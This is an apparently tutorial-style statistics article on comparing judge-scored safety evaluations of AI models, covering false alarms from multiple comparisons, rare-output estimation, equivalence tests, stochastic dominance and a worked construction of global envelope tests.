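# Global envelope tests for comparing the safety scores of several AI models, and their effect on false alarms

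## Safety scores, false alarms and many comparisons

A global envelope test compares whole curves, such as the score distributions of several AI models, against a single band that the curves should rarely leave if the models do not differ. It could be useful in AI safety because evaluators now score many models on many behaviours, and the more comparisons they make, the more likely it is that chance alone produces a gap that looks real.

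### How a model gets a safety score

In a typical safety evaluation, the evaluators run every model on a set of prompts or scenarios that give it an opportunity to misbehave. The responses may be single answers or long conversations with simulated users and tools. A second language model, the judge model, scores each response. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe an open-source tool of this kind in *Bloom*. Its judge scores every response from 1 to 10 for how strongly it shows the behaviour under study, for instance self-preservation or going along with a user's delusions, so a high score is bad. They tested 16 models on four behaviours, with three batches of 100 responses for each model and behaviour. They mainly report the share of responses that score 7 or more, though the tool can also report the average score.

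Other evaluators present the average first. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports about 4,100 test sessions per model. A judge model scored the sessions on several dozen dimensions, and the charts show each model's mean with a 95% confidence interval. Judge-scored audits are now routine. Anthropic has used its auditing tool Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses Petri to test whether models are inclined to sabotage AI research.

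People who make or read such charts use them to rank models. When Anthropic introduced Petri in October 2025 with results for 14 models on 111 scenarios, it named Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest-risk model, ahead of GPT-5 "by a slight margin". The announcement has error bars but no test of that margin. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, found that only 16% of them included any statistical testing.

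A mean also discards a good deal. Take two invented models with 100 responses each. The first scores 3 every time. The second scores 1 on 75 responses and 9 on the other 25. Both have a mean of 3.0, yet only one of them behaves very badly a quarter of the time. The *empirical distribution function* preserves the difference. For each score value $t$, it gives the share of a model's sampled responses that score at or below $t$:

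$$\hat F(t) = \frac{\text{number of responses scoring } t \text{ or less}}{\text{number of responses}}$$

For the first model, this function is 0 at scores 1 and 2 and jumps to 1 at score 3. For the second, it is 0.75 from score 1 to score 8 and reaches 1 at score 9. A *threshold* is a score at which the models are compared in this way. A ten-point scale has nine informative thresholds, because the function is 1 at score 10 for every model.

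### Testing two models

Suppose that models A and B each answer ten prompts, a fresh random draw for each model, and receive these (invented) scores:

- A: 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5
- B: 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9

At threshold 6, A's function equals 1.0 and B's equals 0.5, because all of A's responses score 6 or less and half of B's do. B may be the worse model, or the difference may be due to chance in a sample of ten prompts. The *null hypothesis* is that the two models have the same score distribution and the difference is due to chance alone.

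If the null hypothesis is true, the labels A and B carry no information, and any ten of the twenty scores could as easily have been A's. A *permutation test* makes use of this. It shuffles the labels, recomputes the gap at threshold 6, and repeats, to learn what gaps look like when the models do not differ. With twenty scores one can count every case by hand. There are 184,756 ways to choose which ten scores belong to A. A gap as large as the real one appears only when all five high scores fall on the same side, and that happens in 6,006 of them, or 3.3%. This share is the *p-value*: the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. (It is not the probability that the models are alike, which is how people often read it.)

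An evaluator who tests at the 5% level reports a difference whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less. This rule occasionally produces a *false alarm*, a reported difference between models that do not differ in the quantity being compared. For a single comparison, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

A test can also make the opposite error and miss a real difference. Its *power* is the probability of detecting a difference that exists, and it depends heavily on the number of responses. Suppose B's true rate of scores above 6 is 30% and A's is zero. With ten responses from each model, the test above reaches significance only if B has at least five high scores, which happens just 15% of the time. With thirty responses each, the power rises to about 92%.

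The example is misleading, however, because it tests threshold 6, one of the two places where the gap between A and B is widest. An evaluator who chose that threshold after looking along the whole scale has in effect made nine comparisons, so the 3.3% understates the risk of a false alarm.

### From one comparison to ninety

Five models form 10 pairs. At nine thresholds per pair, that makes 90 comparisons for one behaviour. If no models differ and the tests are independent of one another, the chance of at least one false alarm in $m$ tests at the 5% level is $1 - 0.95^m$, which grows quickly:

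| Models | Pairs | Chance of at least one false alarm among the pairs, if independent | Comparisons at nine thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5% | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 26% | 54 |
| 5 | 10 | 40% | 90 |
| 6 | 15 | 54% | 135 |
| 9 | 36 | 84% | 324 |
| 20 | 190 | over 99.9% | 1,710 |

For 90 independent tests, the formula gives 99%. But comparisons between models are never independent. The pairs A–B and A–C share A's responses, so an unlucky draw for A affects both. Thresholds overlap even more. In the example above, no response scores exactly 6, so the comparisons at thresholds 5 and 6 are identical. This overlap tends to lower the chance of at least one false alarm. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, quotes the 26% for four models and then finds about 19% in a simulation where the models' scores are correlated.

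Without knowing the correlations between the tests, we can only loosely bound the chance of at least one false alarm. If each of $m$ tests has exactly a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is between 5%, when the tests all give false alarms together, and $m$ times 5%, when no two false alarms coincide. The upper limit is 30% for six tests, but for ninety it exceeds 100% and so is uninformative.

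It is also not always obvious what $m$, the number of comparisons, should be. The 16 models in *Bloom* form 120 pairs, or 480 over the four behaviours, and a reader can compare all of them by eye in one figure. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing language models, ranks nine models on a knowledge test and discusses only the eight pairs of neighbours in the ranking. It corrects for all 36 pairs, because a ranking implies all of them and because a common error is to leave out comparisons that were made but not reported. After that correction, a gap of 1.3 percentage points between two models was not significant on a test of 14,042 questions. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), a paper on monitoring safety classifiers, discloses that its family of eight tests was fixed only after the results were in. This weakens any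 correction, because the results could have influenced which tests were included.

### Two error rates

The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false alarm in a set of comparisons. The simplest way to hold it at 5% is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each of $m$ comparisons at the level $0.05/m$. This works however the comparisons are correlated, because the chance of any false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. The Šidák correction uses the slightly higher level $1 - 0.95^{1/m}$, but as *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* points out, its usual guarantee assumes that the comparisons are independent. For 90 comparisons, it raises the level only from 0.00056 to 0.00057.

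The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of reported differences that are false. An evaluator who holds it at 5% and reports 40 differences should expect about two of them to be wrong. The best-known procedure for controlling it is Benjamini and Hochberg's, one of eleven strategies that *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares for evaluations with many models. If no models differ, every reported difference is false, so the false discovery rate equals the chance of reporting at least one false difference. When some differences are real, the two rates differ, and the false discovery rate is easier to keep below a given limit.

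The choice between controlling the family-wise error rate and the false discovery rate depends on what happens after a difference is reported. If a developer will hold back a release because of any one result, or an evaluator will publicly name one company's model as less safe than another's, a single false alarm is enough to do damage, so the family-wise error rate should be controlled. The false discovery rate fits better when an evaluator is screening several dozen dimensions to see which deserve a closer look, and can accept a few false leads. For example, Anthropic presents Petri's judge scores partly as a way to find the transcripts that people should read, and a false lead there wastes an hour of somebody's time. However, controlling the false discovery rate gives no protection to a single result that someone later picks out for a headline.

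A stricter false-alarm rate also makes it easier to miss a new model that is worse than the last. In safety work that is often the more serious error, so the stricter rate is not necessarily the more cautious choice. In the two-model example, with a Bonferroni correction for 90 comparisons, the evaluator could report a difference at a threshold of 6 only if B scored above 6 on at least nine of its ten responses and A never did.

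### Twenty models, ten domains

Real safety scores show the same drawback. Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, tested 20 commercial models in ten domains, including misinformation, self-harm, illegal activities, and privacy and impersonation. Each domain had a written policy and 25 adversarial prompts. The models each answered all 250 prompts in May and June 2025, and a judge model marked each of the 5,000 responses safe or unsafe. Contreras then dropped 24 prompts on which the judge's marks looked inconsistent, which left 4,520 responses. A model's score in a domain is the percentage of its responses that the judge marked safe, and its overall score is the mean over the ten domains. The overall scores ranged from 52.4% for Cohere's Command R to 86.2% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5.

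Contreras began with an analysis of variance, an overall test that compares the spread between the models' means with the spread of the ten domain scores within each model. The ratio of the two, F, should be near 1 if the models do not differ. It was 1.68 (with 19 and 180 degrees of freedom), for a p-value of 0.04, which indicated a difference somewhere among the 20 models. Contreras then compared the 190 pairs using Tukey's method, which applies a single threshold to all pairs to keep the family-wise error rate at 5%. No pair differed significantly, not even the top and bottom models, which were 34 points apart.

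The two results are consistent because the overall test pools evidence from all 20 models and can detect a difference even when no single pair stands out. The study therefore shows that the models differ, but not which ones. Contreras attributes this to the small sample of ten domain scores per model and expects that a larger evaluation would separate the models.

The published figures support that and suggest a second cause. The standard deviations in the study imply that two models had to differ by about 40 points to be significantly different under Tukey's test. The largest gap was 34, so no pair could have passed. (This calculation and the next one are not in the study.) The threshold was so high because the analysis treated differences between domains as noise. Nearly every model did well on misinformation, where the average was 95.7%, and every model did badly on privacy and impersonation,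 where it was 24.3%. Each model's ten scores therefore vary widely, for reasons that have little to do with how the models compare. Removing the domain averages first raises F to about 6.4 and lowers the threshold to about 21 points, which around thirty of the 190 pairs exceed. I would not rely on the exact count, because the calculation assumes equal spread in every domain and the misinformation scores cluster near 100%.

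Mandujano Reyes saw the same effect on a knowledge test given to six models. The F ratio rose from 2.90 to 4.45 when the analysis accounted for which question each score belonged to.

A result that fails a strict correction is therefore poor evidence that two models are alike. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) examines how asking a chatbot for one style changes other aspects of its manner, and runs 156 tests for each combination of model and domain. In one test, asking a Llama model for a professional tone made it seem less friendly, with a p-value of 0.0025. The Bonferroni correction multiplies that by 156, giving 0.39. The paper treats such a result as insufficient evidence under a conservative criterion, not as evidence of no effect. A developer's finding of "no significant difference" in safety between a new model and the last one should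 be read the same way.

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary here because it treats the 90 comparisons as separate chances of error, although many are nearly the same, as thresholds 5 and 6 were for models A and B. Each shuffle of the labels changes all 90 gaps together, so repeated shuffles show how much the comparisons overlap. Can a single test of all the distributions, such as a global envelope test, use that overlap to keep false alarms at a set rate and still find differences that comparing means would miss?

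## Choosing between the mean, the severe tail and the whole distribution

A test of whole distributions is worth running only if the whole distribution matters to the decision. An evaluator could instead compare the models' mean scores, or the share of responses that score above a severity threshold (the *tail*). These comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions on the same data.

### Two models with the same mean

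Equal means can hide very different tails, as in the earlier example. To compare all three quantities, take another invented pair, with 200 responses each on a harm scale from 1 to 10. Model A has 100 responses at score 2 and 100 at score 4. Model B has 175 at score 2 and 25 at score 10. Both average 3.0, and their empirical distribution functions are as follows:

| Threshold | 1 | 2 and 3 | 4 to 9 |
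|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

On this scale, the mean is 10 minus the sum of the function's values at the nine thresholds:

$$\text{mean} = 10 - \sum_{t=1}^{9} \hat F(t)$$

The nine values add up to 7 for both models, because B's lead of 0.375 at two thresholds cancels A's lead of 0.125 at six. If the models' true distributions look like this, a test of means can't tell them apart, however many responses it uses.

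The severe tail, the share of responses scoring 7 or more, depends on a single value of the distribution function. It equals $1 - \hat F(6)$, which is zero for A and 12.5% for B. If the labels carried no information, all 25 severe outputs would go to the same model in fewer than one shuffle in ten million. A whole-distribution test compares the models at each of the nine thresholds, and here it would show differences at eight of them, some in B's favour and some in A's.

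The mean suits a developer who follows one behaviour through dozens of training checkpoints and wants a steady signal, since every response contributes to it. But it gives a move from 1 to 2 the same weight as a move from 9 to 10, so many slightly milder responses can offset a few disastrous ones. Someone deciding whether to release a model usually cares more about the disastrous ones and should compare the severe tails. Comparing whole distributions is useful when nobody can say in advance which scores will move, for instance when a developer wants to know whether an update changed the model's behaviour at all. For a release decision, though, it isn't enough to know that the distributions differ, because the widest gap may not be in the severe tail. In the example, it is at scores 2 and 3, where B looks like the safer model.

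### Counting rare outputs

With 25 severe outputs, B is an easy case. Suppose instead that a model produces only five in 200 responses, that the other model produces none, and that the evaluator chose the threshold in advance. If the models do not differ, the probability that all five fall on one side is

$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{200}{5}}{\binom{400}{5}} \approx 0.06$$

This just misses the 5% level. Six severe outputs against none gives a p-value of about 0.03. If the better model has one severe output, the worse one needs eight to reach the 5% level, because seven against one gives 0.07.

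These counts imply low power. If one model never produces severe outputs and the other produces them 3% of the time, the test detects the difference in 56% of evaluations. If the second model's rate is 1%, the test detects it in fewer than 2%. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. A model that averages one severe output per 1,000 responses has an 82% chance of producing none in 200, yet at a million queries a day it would produce about 1,000 daily. To distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from zero with 90% power, an evaluator would need about 93,000 responses from each model.

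Testing more thresholds does not make up for a lack of severe outputs. With a Bonferroni correction for the 90 comparisons among five models, the evaluator would need twelve severe outputs from one model and none from another to find a significant difference between them.

### Estimating rates too low to count

Many evaluations take only one answer per prompt, so they miss most rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, with no wording designed to bypass safety training. They had each model pick its most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) at every step, which yields one fixed answer per request. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe on this test, each giving a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 random samples per request,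 Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

Ten thousand samples per request is too many for routine use, so Angell and colleagues turned to *importance sampling*. They sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful answers far more often, and then correct for the difference. Each harmful answer $x_i$ counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

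$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

Here $k$ is the number of samples, and $h$ is 1 if a judge model marks the answer harmful and 0 if not. Suppose the unsafe version writes every harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original. If 50 of 500 samples are harmful, each harmful sample counts as 1/1,000, and the estimate is $50/1{,}000/500$, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would most likely produce no harmful answers.

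In tests, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. However, it requires the model's weights, so an outside evaluator cannot use it on a closed model. Errors by the judge also cause errors in the estimate. The experiments covered single exchanges with models that do not reason at length before answering.

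Another method needs only prompts and responses. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with random prompts and keep those with the most severe responses. They then generate similar prompts that are at least as bad, and repeat the process until they reach the rare event. Its probability is the product of the shares kept at each stage, so three rounds that each keep the worst tenth reach an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long responses. Because the prompts are strings of tokens generated from random numbers, they present the probabilities as a common measure for comparing models and warn against reading them as rates in real use.

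Neither method produces the ordinary samples that a permutation test needs. In importance sampling, for example, each model's answers come from its own unsafe version and carry their own weights, so shuffling the model labels would mix answers and weights that differ even when the original models do not. An evaluator who needs to estimate rates this low should do so separately, in addition to any envelope test.

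### Large samples reject equality

Large samples bring a different problem. The null hypothesis is exact equality, and two models with different weights have no reason to agree to the last decimal place. Suppose that 10% of one model's responses and 11% of another's score above some threshold. The usual test statistic, $z$, is the gap divided by its standard error. With 20,000 responses from each model,

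$$z = \frac{0.11 - 0.10}{\sqrt{0.105 \times 0.895 \times 2/20{,}000}} \approx 3.3$$

and the p-value is about 0.001. With 200 responses each, the same gap gives a $z$ of 0.3, and nobody would report it. A report based on the larger sample would not be a false alarm, because the models do differ. The difference may simply be too small to matter.

Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, treat this as a general defect of equality tests, which will always reject given enough data.

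A large gap is sometimes harmless. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked a Llama model whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great, using two wordings that most readers would consider the same question. The model answered "yes" 87.0% of the time to one and 94.8% to the other. With 168,700 samples of each, the p-value was practically zero. To allow for such harmless differences, they widen the null hypothesis. They collect wordings that the user regards as equivalent, estimate the rate of "yes" for each, and report a difference only if the new wording's rate is far from all of them. This reduces power, because the more wordings the set contains, the more likely one noisy estimate is to fall near the new rate by chance.

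### Testing the text itself

An evaluator can also compare the text of the responses instead of their scores. This catches differences that the judges' scores don't measure, but it is even more likely to reject equality because of harmless differences.

The best-known test of this kind addresses a commercial problem. Many companies sell access to open-weight models, and a customer cannot see whether the company has altered the model to save money. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sample responses to the same prompts from the company's service and from the published weights, and test whether the two distributions are equal. They use a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two responses are. Their preferred kernel counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. The test statistic, the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), combines three averages:

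$$\text{MMD} = \text{similarity within } P + \text{similarity within } Q - 2 \times \text{similarity between } P \text{ and } Q$$

If the service ($Q$) runs the published model ($P$), responses from different sources should be as similar as responses from the same source, and the MMD should be near zero. The p-value comes from fresh samples of the published model or from shuffling the labels.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against watermarked models and models stored at lower numerical precision. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial services for Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11, for less than a dollar per audit. The test can also detect changes with no obvious bearing on the prompts. More than half of the time, it detected a change in how a Llama model continued Wikipedia articles after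 the model was briefly trained on computer code. This is useful to a customer who wants the original model, but a safety evaluator learns only that something changed.

The choice of kernel determines which differences the test can detect. Gao and colleagues note that if the kernel depends only on whether a response passes an automatic check, the test only compares pass rates. If the kernel equals 1 when two responses have the same safety score and 0 otherwise, the MMD is the sum of the squared differences between the models' shares at each score. For models A and B above, that sum is about 0.41, and the severe outputs contribute only 4% of it. A general-purpose kernel can therefore give very little weight to severe outputs, which matter most for safety.

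Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare the meaning of responses instead of their exact words. They convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compute one set of similarities between pairs of responses from the original setting, and another between responses from the original and the changed setting. The distance between these two sets is the effect size. To get a p-value, they shuffle the responses rather than the similarities and recompute the distance, because each response appears in many pairs and the similarities are therefore not exchangeable.

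In one experiment, nine models answered a healthcare question in the role of each of eight characters. For GPT-4, the four medical roles made no significant difference, while playing a comedian or a peer reviewer did. Of the 72 combinations of model and role, 18 were significant at the 5% level, against about four expected by chance if the roles had no effect. Another experiment kept the prompt fixed and compared other models with GPT-4, and only SmolLM and Llama-3.1 differed significantly. The rest are still different models from GPT-4, so their non-significant results reflect the sample size and the similarity measure more than any equivalence to GPT-4.

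With more data, such tests reject equality in almost every comparison. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared all 630 pairs of 36 open-weight models using Model Equality Testing and two other methods, and every method rejected equality for every pair. They also changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message) of five models without changing the weights. Model Equality Testing rejected equality in 10 of 15 cases, including three of the five in which the new system prompt was a single space. The text distributions may really have changed in those cases, but the rejections would have led an auditor to wrongly accuse a company of swapping the model. Wang and colleagues' own test, which compares the software tools that models choose, rejected equality in only one of the 15 cases.

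### Differences large enough to matter

The most direct remedy is to decide in advance on the smallest difference that matters, the *margin*. Liu and Gandy distinguish three null hypotheses about the gap between two distributions. The table applies them to the invented models with rates of 10% and 11% and 20,000 responses each, for a margin of 2 percentage points:

| Null hypothesis | What a rejection supports | Result in the example |
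|---|---|---|
| The gap is zero | The models differ | Reject |
| The gap is at most 2 points | The models differ by more than 2 points | Do not reject |
| The gap is at least 2 points | The models differ by less than 2 points | Reject |

So the models are different but equivalent for practical purposes. In a real example from *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, four models scored significantly differently in the two languages, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, well within the benchmark's margin of 10.

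The last row of the table is an *equivalence test*, the right test for a developer who wants to claim that a new model is no different from the old one. Its simplest version is two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gap above the margin and one to rule out a gap below minus the margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) applies this test to the claim that shrinking a model loses almost nothing. Establishing equivalence takes a lot of data. If two models each have 20 failures in 200 responses, a gap of up to about 5 points in either direction is still plausible. To establish equivalence within 2 points, an evaluator would need about 1,200 responses from each model, even if the observed rates were identical.

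*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, avoids having to choose a margin by reporting the tightest one its data support. Liu and Gandy propose a margin based on the tester's desired power. Both approaches are transparent, but they tie the margin to the size of the study rather than to the harm. In a safety evaluation, the margin should also depend on the score. An extra percentage point of responses above score 2 may be trivial, but an extra percentage point above score 9 means 10,000 more extreme responses per million. For the most severe scores, the margin that matters may be smaller than the sample can resolve, and the evaluator should report when this is the case.

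Another remedy is to test only the severe thresholds. If scores of 7 and above are the concern, thresholds 6 to 9 are enough, and a harmless shift from score 2 to score 3 can no longer cause a rejection. For five models, this cuts the number of comparisons from 90 to 40. The gain in power is small. With a Bonferroni correction, a rejection requires eleven severe outputs against none, instead of twelve. The main benefit is that any rejection concerns severe behaviour. However, the evaluator would miss a drift from score 2 to score 5, which might be an early warning.

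Developers often only want to know whether a new model is worse than the current one, and a one-sided test fits that case. It counts only gaps in the harmful direction, which halves the p-value when the severe outputs all come from the new model. Five severe outputs against none now gives 0.03. However, the developer cannot use this test to claim that the new model is safer. The developer must fix the direction, the margin, the thresholds and the list of comparisons before seeing the results. Some sequential tests for monitoring successive releases also tolerate small shifts.

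### Which distribution is safer?

Equality tests do not show which model is better. *Stochastic dominance* gives a direction to the comparison of whole distributions. On a scale where high scores are bad, model A is safer than model B in the first-order sense if

$$F_A(t) \ge F_B(t) \text{ at every threshold } t$$

and the inequality is strict at one or more of them. Here $F$ is the true distribution function, which $\hat F$ estimates. A then has no more responses than B above any score, and anyone who agrees that higher scores are worse should prefer it, however they weigh the scores.

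The drawback is that many pairs of models cannot be ordered, because neither model dominates if their curves cross. The curves always cross when two models have equal means but different distributions, because the values at the nine thresholds have the same sum for both models.

Second-order dominance settles more cases. It compares the average score of the worst share of responses, for every possible share:

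| Worst share of responses | Model A's average | Model B's average |
|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 4 | 10 |
| One quarter | 4 | 6 |
| One half | 4 | 4 |
| All | 3 | 3 |

A's average is never higher than B's, so A is safer in the second-order sense. Risk-averse people, who would not accept a few disasters in return for many slightly milder responses, should prefer A.

*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) used both orders of dominance to rank language models on a combination of eight automatic metrics. Flan-T5 came sixth by mean win rate, a common summary of how often a model beats the others, but close to last under both orders. Its worst responses were very bad, and a win rate does not measure how much a model loses by.

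Real curves often cross slightly, so Nitsure and colleagues also measure how far a pair falls short of dominance. They rank each model's responses from best to worst, square the score gap at each rank, and compute the share of the total that comes from gaps contradicting the claim. For the invented models, the share is 0.25 for the claim that A is safer and 0.75 for the claim that B is, so A comes closer to dominating. Without the squaring, both shares would be 0.5, because the means are equal. Their significance tests assume that scores have a smooth distribution. Judge scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, so the tests' error rates may not hold for them.

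Developers can also build a weaker form of dominance into safety training. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) modifies Safe RLHF, which trains a model to be helpful while limiting its *mean* harm, as predicted by a separate cost model. The paper replaces the limit on the mean with a requirement on the whole distribution of costs. The trained model's cost reductions relative to the starting model, summed over the quantiles where its costs are lower, must reach a set total. This is weaker than dominance because it ignores quantiles where costs rise.

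One of several trained variants of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, gave weight only to the highest costs. The cost model rated 97% of this variant's responses safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the starting model. The variant's mean cost was still higher than Safe RLHF's, but its worst responses had lower costs. An evaluator's choice between the two would therefore depend on whether they compared means or tails.

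The advantage over Safe RLHF did not hold for every variant. The variant that weighted all quantiles equally reached 92%, and one that focused on a single quantile reached 88%, both with wide variation between training runs. The cost model also supplied the training signal, so it is not an independent measure. Chittepu and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4o-mini compare responses on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. The variant trained on the highest costs beat Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts and lost on 24.9%, a lead smaller than the variation between its three training runs. A variant that gave some weight to every quantile, but more to the costly ones, had a clearer lead, winning on 30.4% and losing on 20.7%.

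## Building a global envelope step by step

To compare two models at every threshold at once, an evaluator can treat the gap between their empirical distribution functions as a curve:

$$D(t) = \hat F_A(t) - \hat F_B(t)$$

The evaluator shuffles the model labels, as in any permutation test, to produce more curves of this kind. With three or more models, each curve has one segment per model or pair of models. An *envelope* is a band around the shuffled curves. If the observed curve leaves the band, the evaluator reports a difference. The chance of a false alarm depends on how the evaluator builds the band.

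### Why pointwise envelopes fail

The simplest band treats each threshold separately. At each one, the evaluator sorts the shuffled gaps and cuts off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%, which leaves a *pointwise envelope*. If the models do not differ, the observed gap has a 5% chance of falling outside the envelope at any given threshold. But people read the whole curve and notice an exit anywhere. With nine independent thresholds, the chance of at least one exit would be about 37%. Overlap between the thresholds lowers this chance, but it stays above 5%.

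Spatial statisticians summarise a pattern of points, such as the trees in a forest, as a curve over distance and compare it with curves from simulated patterns. Brian Ripley, and independently Julian Besag and Peter Diggle, introduced pointwise envelopes for this comparison in 1977. Ripley already warned that the error over the whole curve was larger than the error at one distance, but many users treated the plot as a test of the whole curve.

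In *Global envelope tests for spatial processes*, Myllymäki, Mrkvička and colleagues (2013) examined 337 particles in a cell membrane. The null hypothesis was that the particles lie at random, apart from a minimum distance between them. The band ran from the smallest to the largest value among 99 simulated patterns at each distance. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the observed curve leaves this band is 2% at any one distance, but it was about 36% over the whole range of distances. The 2017 journal version is the usual reference for the method.

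In 1981 Ripley proposed a band that controls the error over the whole curve. To build it, one measures each curve's largest distance from the expected curve, finds the value that only 5% of these distances exceed, and draws the band that far above and below the expected curve. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a classical comparison of two distributions, works the same way. Such a band has the same width everywhere, which reduces its power when the curves vary more in some places than in others, as they do for safety scores. With 200 responses per model, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov band reaches about 0.136 to either side of zero (somewhat less on a scale with few distinct scores). If one model had no severe outputs, the other would need 28 for the difference to leave the band at a severe threshold, but only six to be significant in a test of that threshold alone.

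The constant-width band did not reject the null hypothesis for the membrane particles, but the bands that Myllymäki and colleagues proposed, which are narrower where the simulated curves vary less, did. These bands showed that the particles repel each other at very short distances and cluster slightly at about 15 pixels. They did not confirm an attraction at larger distances that the pointwise plot had suggested. *A Formal Graphical Inference Framework for Combining Effect Size with Statistical Significance* (Mrkvička, Kuronen and Myllymäki, 2026) reports a similar contrast in data on population growth in 112 countries, where a constant cut-off flagged one point and a varying cut-off flagged 22.

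### The procedure

A *global envelope* controls the chance that the curve leaves the band anywhere. An evaluator builds one as follows:

1. Compute the observed curve from the real model labels.
2. Shuffle the labels $s$ times and recompute the curve each time. This gives $N = s + 1$ curves, including the observed one.
3. At each threshold, rank the values of all $N$ curves.
4. Combine each curve's ranks into a single measure of how extreme it is, and order the curves by that measure.
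5. Set aside the most extreme curves, up to a share $\alpha$ of the total. If several curves tie and there is no room for all of them, keep them all.
6. At each threshold, take the minimum and maximum of the remaining curves. These are the edges of the band.

With 999 shuffles and $\alpha$ at 5%, there are 1,000 curves, and the evaluator sets aside at most 50. The procedure removes whole curves, whereas a pointwise envelope cuts off values at each threshold separately. A shuffled curve that is extreme at thresholds 7, 8 and 9 therefore counts only once toward the 50. In this way, the method uses the overlap between thresholds, which Bonferroni ignores.

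Step 4 leaves a choice. The original measure is the *extreme rank*. Let $r_i(t)$ be the rank of curve $i$ at threshold $t$, counted from the smallest value. Then

$$R_i(t) = \min\{r_i(t),\ N + 1 - r_i(t)\}, \qquad R_i = \min_t R_i(t)$$

$R_i(t)$ is the rank of curve $i$ at threshold $t$, counted from whichever end is nearer, so the largest and smallest values both get rank 1. A curve's extreme rank $R_i$ is the smallest value of $R_i(t)$ across all thresholds. If only gaps in the harmful direction matter, the evaluator counts only from that end.

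Dividing $R_i(t)$ by $N$ gives the curve's one-sided p-value at that threshold, so ordering curves by extreme rank is the same as ordering them by their smallest p-value. Mrkvička and colleagues point out that this nearly reproduces Westfall and Young's 1993 multiple-testing procedure. The envelope adds a graphical display and better ways of dealing with ties.

### A case small enough to count

Suppose that model A's four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and model B's four score 5, 6, 7 and 8. There are 70 ways to choose which four scores belong to A, so the evaluator can use every split once instead of shuffling at random. The table shows the observed gap, the number of splits that produce exactly that gap, and the resulting band:

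| Threshold | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed gap | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Splits with this gap | 35 | 15 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 15 | 35 |
| Band | ±0.25 | ±0.5 | ±0.75 | ±0.5 | ±0.75 | ±0.5 | ±0.25 |

At threshold 4, only the real split has a gap of 1, and only its mirror image, with A and B exchanged, has a gap of −1, so both curves have extreme rank 1. The next 14 curves tie at extreme rank 3. The band can leave out at most 5% of the 70 curves, which is 3.5, so it leaves out the first two but not the next 14. It therefore spans the other 68 curves, and the observed curve falls outside it at threshold 4.

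The p-value is the share of curves at least as extreme as the observed one. Here it is 2/70, or about 0.029. A Bonferroni correction for seven thresholds would multiply the p-value at threshold 4 by seven, giving 0.20, which is not significant.

With three responses from each model, there are only 20 splits, so the p-value of a two-sided test cannot fall below 2/20, or 0.10, however different the models are. Every permutation test has a minimum p-value because the real data are always one of the arrangements counted. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives this minimum as $1/n!$ for $n$ observations. It is higher here because reordering the responses within a model leaves the curve unchanged, and because a two-sided test also counts the split that swaps the two models. The minimum for a one-sided test is 1/20, or 0.05.

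### The p-value and the band

For any measure $M$ that gives smaller values to more extreme curves, with $M_0$ for the observed curve, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{\text{number of curves with } M_i \le M_0}{N}$$

Myllymäki and colleagues proved that the p-value and the band lead to the same decision for the extreme rank. If no two curves have the same value at any threshold, the observed curve leaves the band exactly when $p \le \alpha$. The equivalence also holds for the refined measures described below.

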